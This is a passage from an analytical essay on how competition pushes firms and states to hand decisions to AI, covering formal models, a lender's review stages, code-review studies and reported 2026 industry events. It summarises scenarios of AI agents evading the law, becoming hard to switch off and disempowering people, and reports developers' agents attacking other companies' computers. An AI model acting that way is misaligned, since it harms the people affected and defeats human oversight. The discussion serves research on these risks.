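where D₀ and R₀ are the sizes at the start. The left-hand side is known as the log-odds of the delegating firms' market share. It is zero when they have half the market, and it rises by s every year.

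If delegating firms start with 1 per cent of the market, D₀ / R₀ is 1/99 and its logarithm is about −4.6, so they reach half the market in 4.6 / s years. This takes about 92 years if they grow 5 per cent a year faster than firms that don't delegate, and about 9 years if they grow 50 per cent a year faster. After 20 years they would have less than 3 per cent of the market in the slow case and more than 99 per cent in the fast one. The prediction that "those who delegate will win" is therefore of little use without an estimate of s.

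If firms that delegate grow faster than their competitors by s a year, a rule that slows their growth by c a year reduces that advantage to s − c. If c is smaller than s, the rule only delays their takeover of the market. If c is larger, they lose market share. But the rule has to apply everywhere they compete, or they can grow somewhere else.

A firm can lose market share without going out of business. In the model, firms that refuse to delegate still grow at the rate g, and their owners might be content with that for decades. Losing share is more dangerous in an industry such as chip design, where a firm has to spread enormous development costs over its sales.

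The model also assumes that no firm ever changes its mind. A more general formula, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution, allows for that. Let z be the percentage of its decisions that a firm delegates, and w the factor by which the firm grows in a year. The change in the average of z across the market, counting larger firms for more, is

[Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / w̄,

where w̄ is the average growth factor. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how far the firms that delegate more are also the ones that grow more. The other term is the average of each firm's own change in z, weighted by its growth.

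For example, suppose two firms of equal size delegate 20 and 60 per cent of their decisions. If the second grows by 10 per cent in a year and the first stays the same size, that alone raises the average from 40 per cent to about 41. If each firm also delegates another 10 percentage points of its decisions, the average reaches about 51 per cent. Managers watch their rivals and can buy the same software, so most of the spread will probably come from firms changing their own practice. Delegation could then spread through a market in much less than the 92 years. It would also depend on managers' decisions, which a law or an agreement can influence.

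### Three arguments from evolution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that run as software and can duplicate and edit themselves, some of them copied from human brains. In one of his scenarios, they hand over so many of their mental functions to specialised programs that eventually nothing conscious is left, though the economy carries on. In another, minds that spend time on hobbies, art and friendship lose out to minds that only work.

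In these scenarios the minds vary in how they are built and how they spend their time. Their copies inherit both almost perfectly, and the minds that earn enough to pay for more copies multiply. This would be natural selection in nearly the full biological sense, but only if the minds controlled their own copying and kept their earnings. Today's AI systems generally do neither, since companies decide how many copies to run and collect the revenue. Natural selection doesn't describe firms well either, because they seldom produce new firms that resemble them.

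Bostrom presented the scenarios as possibilities and asked what could prevent them. He concluded that preventing them might require a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a world government. A singleton could make the ruthless way of life unprofitable, whereas a country that tried this alone would lose ground to the others. In terms of the model, c has to be larger than s everywhere at once.

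In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition could lead ordinary companies to hand over their work to machines. In his story, software first helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers then find that it can do nearly all of their job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, start to trade mainly with one another because they can make deals faster that way. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of them have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

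Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing. They also have no legal case, because under competition law they would have to show that consumers are worse off, and the companies are selling people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies have less and less reason to please anyone, and eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

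Critch then changes the details of the story, but it ends the same way each time. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries that relax their rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs too. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. He infers that fixing or shutting down a single company's AI might achieve little if the pressure to produce stayed the same.

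In this story, companies vary in how much they automate. They keep the practices that work, which rivals copy by buying the same software. Customers and trading partners favour the companies that produce and negotiate fastest. All of this already happens among firms, so Critch's account of how automation spreads is plausible, at least where customers can switch suppliers. His ending also requires the companies' owners to lose control of what the companies earn. A later section discusses whether they would.

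Directors could give up much of their control themselves. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week to review the AI's decisions, and the meetings make the company slower than its competitors. The board may tell the AI to stop waiting for approval. The AI obeys, and the directors have a little less say. Every board might wish the others would bring their meetings back.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies natural selection to the AI systems themselves, using three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will differ because companies and armies will give them different goals and restrictions. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing systems, or at least reuse their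 designs and training data. Agents that are more useful, or only seem to be, will spread faster because they will attract more users.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour bad traits as well as good ones. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to make more money. An agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to still be running next year. Staff check an agent's output carefully at first, but after months without a correction, managers drop the checks to save money. Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whatever they intend.

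He cites the history of AI research as evidence that this has begun. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows developers giving up some control for performance, but it isn't evidence of selection for selfishness, since nobody has found that today's systems spread by working against their users.

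Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decide which dogs may breed and have often killed aggressive ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, whereas selection by people produces the traits those people want. Likewise, GPT-5 exists because human developers decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

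Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so there are no separate lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly works by small changes. They reject the objection that an AI might pretend to be obedient so that its developers keep it, because such an AI would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems had "gone feral" by copying themselves without human permission and competing for computing power.

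This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems will evolve to be selfish, but a much weaker one to the claim that people will delegate more to them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI. A company under pressure may want an agent that never waits for approval, and if it chooses carefully, it will get one. Competition can also improve safety, as it has among airlines, because passengers notice crashes and avoid the airline responsible. But customers can't easily see whether an engineer or a program approved a chip, and many wouldn't mind either way.

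### Whether rivals could agree to hold back

Competition may well be weaker than these arguments imply. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so few parties would have to agree to limit it, and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders would also have capable AI advisers, which could warn them that they were about to lose control and help them negotiate terms. If those advisers are truthful, a handful of powerful people seem unlikely to keep competing until they lose their power when they could agree not to.

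They also meet repeatedly, which changes the dilemma. Suppose the two chip firms make their choice every year, and each keeps the review for as long as the other does but drops it for good if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year, when it gets 9 instead of 7, but loses 2 in every later year, when it gets 5 instead of 7. Even without a government or contract to enforce the review, cheating leaves the firm no better off overall if its leaders give next year's result at least half as much weight as this year's.

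This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm takes two years to discover that its rival has dropped its review, the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, and if it takes three years, to about 0.79. Delegation is easy to hide, because a firm can keep engineers who sign whatever the software recommends, and outsiders can't distinguish this from a real review. AI might make inspections easier, but each firm would have to let the other's AI examine its code and training data, which are its most valuable secrets. Each would also have to trust the inspecting AI.

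The prospect of future rounds doesn't deter cheating if one round can settle the contest. A state that expects a decisive military lead from a year of faster automation has little reason to fear what its rival will do the year after. Competition between governments also limits regulation, because a country with strict rules may lose companies to one with looser rules, as in Critch's variant about banks.

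The effect of an agreement also depends on who makes it. A few companies develop the leading models, but many thousands of firms decide whether to let those models approve designs, set prices or hire staff. An agreement among the developers could slow the arrival of better models without affecting any of those decisions. An agreement might also protect only the people who made it. For example, the leaders of two states and five companies could agree to terms that preserved their own control while everyone else lost theirs, which would be power concentration.

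The case for coordination is strong where there are few rivals, each can see what the others are doing, and no single round is decisive. These conditions may in some years hold for the development of new models, but they don't hold for the ordinary use of AI by businesses, where a general law is more likely to work than an agreement.

### What AI developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested part of this. In July a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*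 (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while without collapsing. They provide little evidence about the dilemma, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the whole industry should slow down when safeguards can't keep pace. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, but he now believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, agree on common safety standards and coordinate internationally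 on the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised to give evaluators access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The speed of these replies supports the view that a small group of rivals can talk to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating to test each other's models for safety problems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. But the deal would cover only models already on sale, so neither company would learn what the other was training.

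On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company that breaks the accord pays no fine, so the only added incentive to comply is the embarrassment it may suffer.

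Meanwhile, the companies kept selling. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists the launches of early October, including an Anthropic model that the company said cost about 75 per cent less to run than its predecessor, and a Google agent that plans work and connects to a customer's business systems. Products like these make it cheaper for other firms to delegate. The companies had informally agreed to improve safety and slow the growth of capabilities, but not to sell less. Critics still called the agreement a cartel. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they supply, so an agreement that actually slowed them down might need a government's permission.

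A better test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It had gone public 11 days before the announcement, raising 81.3 billion dollars, so it now had public shareholders who might object to the delay.

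Anthropic postponed training without being forced to by an accident and without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In the simplest version of the dilemma, no company would do this. However, the delay was initially six weeks, and smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic may also expect to gain from a reputation for caution. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI should become, but UA.News does not report that OpenAI postponed any training. Six weeks is too short to show whether a company that holds back loses customers, and Anthropic has said only that it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready by January.

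Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. UA.News' *Шість тижнів паузи й «стеля» для надрозуму* (2026), the Ukrainian version of the same report, adds that the law would limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Such a law would burden every American developer equally, as the fine did the two chip firms, but it would not bind developers in China. Because these rules concern how companies build and release models, a chip firm could still drop its engineers' review when using a model it had already bought.

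## From machine advice to machine decision

The chip firms in the last section could either keep their engineers' review or drop it. Most organisations can also keep part of a review, and so hand over a decision in several smaller steps.

### One decision at four stages

A lender might hand its loan decisions to software in four stages. At the advice stage, the software scores each applicant, and a loan officer reads the application and the score before deciding. At the approval stage, the software drafts the whole decision, including the amount and the interest rate, and the officer accepts or changes it. At the sampling stage, the software's decisions take effect at once, and staff check some of them afterwards. At the last stage, staff look at an individual application only if the applicant complains, though managers may still watch totals, such as how many borrowers default.

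An officer handles every application at both the advice and approval stages, but has to form a view of the applicant only at the advice stage, when the machine provides just a score. At the approval stage, the machine provides a finished decision, which the officer can accept with one click but needs a reason to reject.

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a day. An officer takes 15 minutes to decide an application with the help of a machine's score, or five minutes to check a decision the machine has drafted. Checking every draft would take 10,000 minutes a day, or about 21 people working eight hours each. Three people could check 288 drafts, or about 14 per cent.

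| Stage | Officer's time per application | Staff needed | Share of applications a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 15 minutes | 63 | 100 per cent |
| Approval | 5 minutes | 21 | 100 per cent |
| Sampling | 5 minutes for each one checked | 3 | 14 per cent |
| No review | None | 0 | Only complaints |

The lender could also keep the approval stage in name while cutting the staff. If three people had to approve all 2,000 applications, they would have 43 seconds for each. Every decision would still carry an officer's name, but the officer would rarely have time to read the application.

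A random sample of 14 per cent is good at catching frequent mistakes but much worse at catching rare ones. If a faulty update made the software reject all 40 of the applications that came from one district each day, the three reviewers would see about six of them on the first day. A mistake that affects one application in 10,000 would happen about once a week, and the reviewers would see a case about once every seven weeks.

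### What moves a lender to the next stage

The move from advice to approval mainly saves time. Once managers notice that officers nearly always follow the score, having them work out each decision from scratch seems wasteful. In the example, the lender can do without 42 of its 63 officers.

Rising volume and competition on speed then push the lender towards checking only a sample of drafts. If applications triple, checking every draft takes 63 people again, but three people can still check 288 drafts and estimate the software's error rate about as well as before. A rival that answers in seconds will also attract applicants who don't want to wait for an officer.

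Better software makes checking harder to justify. At 60 dollars an hour, a five-minute check costs 5 dollars. If officers find a mistake in one application in 100, the lender pays 500 dollars for each mistake it catches, which is worthwhile if the average mistake costs more. If the software improves until only one application in 1,000 contains a mistake, catching one costs 5,000 dollars. Each remaining mistake may do as much harm as before, but the lender has less reason to look for it. The same calculation can lead the lender to give up sampling. At that error rate, three reviewers would find a mistake only every three or four days, and a manager looking for savings might well question whether they were needed.

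Officers may also come to defer to the software. An officer at the approval stage checks 96 drafts a day. If one draft in 100 contains a mistake, the officer comes across about one a day, but if the rate falls to one in 1,000, the officer comes across one about every two working weeks. Few people can keep reading closely after agreeing with the last 900 drafts.

Officers also have reason to agree with the software to avoid blame. An officer who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice alone, whereas one who accepts a bad draft can point to the software and to colleagues who accepted similar drafts. Managers, by contrast, may want an officer's signature so that they have somebody to hold responsible. That could keep a lender at the approval stage long after its officers have stopped changing anything, particularly where the law requires human review, which a later section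 discusses. It is hard to say how strong these motives are in practice, and their strength presumably depends on how a firm treats honest mistakes.

### Whether the reviewer improves the result

If officers reliably improved decisions, a lender would lose something by dropping them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, so that tests with different scoring systems can be combined. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

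The average obscures the fact that combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, code or images, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for people with AI would be at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

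A reviewer can make results worse by overruling the software when it is right. Let e be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the lender's officers correct half of the software's mistakes and wrongly change 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the software gets 10 per cent of 2,000 decisions wrong, the officers correct 100 mistakes and add 36, which leaves 136 instead of 200. If it gets only 1 per cent wrong, they correct 10 and add about 40, which leaves about 50 instead of 20. The officers are equally skilled in both cases, but they add more mistakes than they correct once the software's error rate falls below about 4 per cent.

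People can stay useful for longer if they intervene only when they know something the software doesn't, such as why an applicant spent a year out of work, which would lower f. The newer analysis fits that advice, since combinations did better when people and AI took different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

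The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a lender may not want to. It might accept forty needless refusals to stop ten loans that would have ruined the borrowers. The experiments don't settle this either, because they mostly compare average scores, which reveal little about how well people catch a rare disaster. They also vary enormously in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so a particular lender cannot decide from the pooled figures whether to keep its officers.

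*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of work at the sampling stage. AI agents searched for the papers, screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check. They also had an agent from a different family of models check a random sample, but warn that different models can make similar errors.

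### Code review under pressure

Software companies record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change to their code, so researchers can observe one of them handing over a decision to machines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company with several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. Its engineers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are merged into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

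By the tenth month, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests (proposed code changes) as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by review software rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

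People reviewed more pull requests in total than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. On those percentages, the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Much of the extra reviewing was light. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, though the records can't show whether they did.

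The company doesn't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, and the AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. There was more code than people could read, and late in the period the company began letting software approve some changes. The officer's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the loss of review.

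So far there is no sign that quality fell suddenly. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes, and were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But these measures miss security flaws, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may move more slowly. Its managers could reasonably take the stable figures as a reason to cut human review further, and would learn of any slower damage only later.

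The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes the difference. Among developers who run fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. Their work got less review than other people's even before they had the agents, so they may not be a good guide to what everyone else will do.

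Interviews with developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests, although the accompanying survey cannot prove this. In the survey, 39 to 46 per cent of developers used AI to draft review comments with a person involved, and 13 to 23 per cent let it produce comments autonomously. A quarter used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. Selecting changes this way can reveal far more mistakes than checking a random sample of the same size, but the reviewer is then unlikely to see mistakes that the software does not flag as doubtful.

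### How far other firms have gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of companies' AI use, found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above 1 billion dollars were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and few respondents were scaling agents in any one department. The share was 12 per cent in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

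ITPro's *A striking finding this year* notes that 37 per cent reported some effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. Large firms are therefore adopting agents faster than they are reporting profits from them, which suggests that they expect gains later or fear falling behind. The survey does not measure how much the agents decide. A firm scaling agents might have an employee approve everything they produce, or might check nothing.

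Figures for AI-written code leave the same gap, because they don't show how much of the code an engineer has read. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put it at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

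Anthropic says an automated reviewer, also built on Claude, now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. In the company's test on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool improves on human review alone. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, the same problem that led the company in He and colleagues' study to automate.

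In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

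Work that Claude leads could be at either the approval stage or the sampling stage of the loan example, because the definition requires supervision but does not specify how much of the output the supervisor reads. Other figures from the same release show how little people can look at directly. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

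The index also relies on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company drew on internal messages and documents and used its own models to make the ratings. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to come from rating error alone, but a model's ratings of when another model "led" a task could easily be off by several points. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

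METR has since provided a partial outside check. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff between August and October, and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants and seldom to replace their own work. This is compatible with the index, which puts nearly three quarters of the work below the "leads" level. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other developers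 go faster.

### People who hand over their own judgement

People can defer to a machine without an employer or a quota pushing them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position on plans to clear it. Taking advice does not in itself count as disempowerment, and losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

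Conversations rarely reveal what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues looked mostly for signs of potential disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion or a user asking it to settle moral questions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

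Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

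Some people also appeared to have already acted against their own values or on false beliefs. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such actions appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and distorted beliefs that users had adopted appeared in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret following advice have no reason to go back and tell the AI.

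The study covers one week and one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company. It also concerns private users, who may behave differently from a loan officer with a manager and a rulebook. Sharma and colleagues nonetheless see a connection with work, because they expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before competing against AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their members pass on judgements that are not really their own, important work could stop reflecting human values even while people still hold the jobs.

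Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. Developers use human feedback to train their models, so they could end up rewarding a model for deciding on people's behalf. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, people had come to trust them more, or different people had started leaving ratings.

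## Government, law and armed force

A lender that replaces its loan officers still needs borrowers, but a state that found other sources of revenue, administration and force might need its citizens for very little. If states serve citizens partly because they need them, as one long-standing view in political science holds, such a state would have less reason to serve them.

### What a state needs from its people

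Historians of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of the crown's attempts to raise taxes, because a king who wanted merchants' money had to offer them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's broader version of this argument, in which states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend the vote. Autocrats face some of the same pressure. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule, and Kulveit and colleagues count this among the causes of their turn to democracy about two generations later.

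Suppose a government spends 100 million dollars on training, and the people it trains earn an extra 400 million over their careers. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets 120 million back, so it gains 20 million even if ministers don't care about the trainees. If machines do much of that work more cheaply and the extra earnings fall to 100 million, the government gets back only 30 million. It may still fund the training because voters insist on it, but it now loses 70 million.

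Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to public investment in general. They argue that once governments and companies earn their money from AI, they will lose the incentive to invest in people. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and serve their citizens worse than other countries. Drago and Laine reject the reply that parents will always want human teachers, because wanting teachers does not fund a school. They would start to worry that the curse had begun when a rich country's government revenue came to look more like an oil state's. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

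The argument relies on the state acting like an investor, which is only partly true. Governments spend heavily on pensions for people who will never work again, largely because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that powerful organisations also care about people who can remove them from power, so the disagreement is about whether votes would still protect people who had little else to bargain with.

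Officials also protect citizens, though less visibly. A benefits officer may find an exception to a rule that would leave a family homeless, and a tax inspector may tell a journalist about an improper instruction. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their controllers really control them, don't take bribes, build rival power bases or resist orders out of conviction. Leaders will like all three qualities, but citizens have reason to welcome only the first two, because the third would remove a protection they now have.

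The law could change in a similar way. Politicians might keep passing statutes while asking AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if machines both wrote and interpreted laws, the laws could become too complex for people to use without a machine's help. A tenant could still sue a landlord, but would have to trust a program's account of the tenant's rights.

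### Orders that people can refuse

Soldiers and police matter most when a government wants to use force against its own people. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A ruler who expects such refusals will avoid some orders, and will avoid angering the part of the population from which the army recruits.

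Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 people to carry it out, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each is 95 per cent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. If software that always obeys takes over 45 of the 50 posts, it succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. In real chains of command, a refusal is less likely to stop an order, since a commander can often replace an officer who refuses. But the example shows that a government could remove most of the protection that possible refusals provide while leaving people in several of the posts.

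The power to refuse orders can also do harm. Officers who can reject a tyrant's order can also reject an elected government's, and human police can ignore a court that tells them to protect a minority. Software that obeyed the law, not just whoever was in office, might be safer than human soldiers or police. But someone would still have to decide what the law required in disputed cases, and the people most likely to control that decision are the ones the law is supposed to restrain.

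Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could weaken protest, the last resort of people with no other leverage. Cheap surveillance might let a state detect a demonstration while organisers are still planning it.

### What oil money did to governments

No state has yet drawn its revenue mainly from AI, so the best available evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by income from a resource such as oil. These states have less need of their people as taxpayers but still need them as soldiers and officials.

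Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He placed each state on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated an equation of this form:

democracy = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × log of income + b₄ × Muslim share of population + b₅ × membership of the OECD + b₆ × earlier democracy + an effect for each year.

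The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. Ross measured oil and minerals by their exports as a percentage of national income. He measured the factors that change over time five years before the democracy score, to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause.

He estimated b₁ at about −0.035, so a state whose oil exports equal 45 per cent of its income, as Angola's and Nigeria's did in the 1990s, would lose about 1.5 points on the scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to private owners.

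Oil also raises incomes, and higher incomes are associated with more democracy, so the net effect depends on how rich a country already is. For a country of 20 million people that starts to export 10 billion dollars of oil a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was 800 dollars beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was 8,000. This fits the experience of Norway, Britain and the United States, where large discoveries did no visible harm to democracy.

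Ross then tested possible explanations for the oil effect. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and including those taxes in the equation reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Including military spending reduced it by 6 per cent, on weaker evidence, and he found no sign that oil led to larger armies. So the loss of taxpayers' leverage seems to explain part of the oil effect, but not most of it. Some specialists doubt even that. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

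### The dispute over the oil curse

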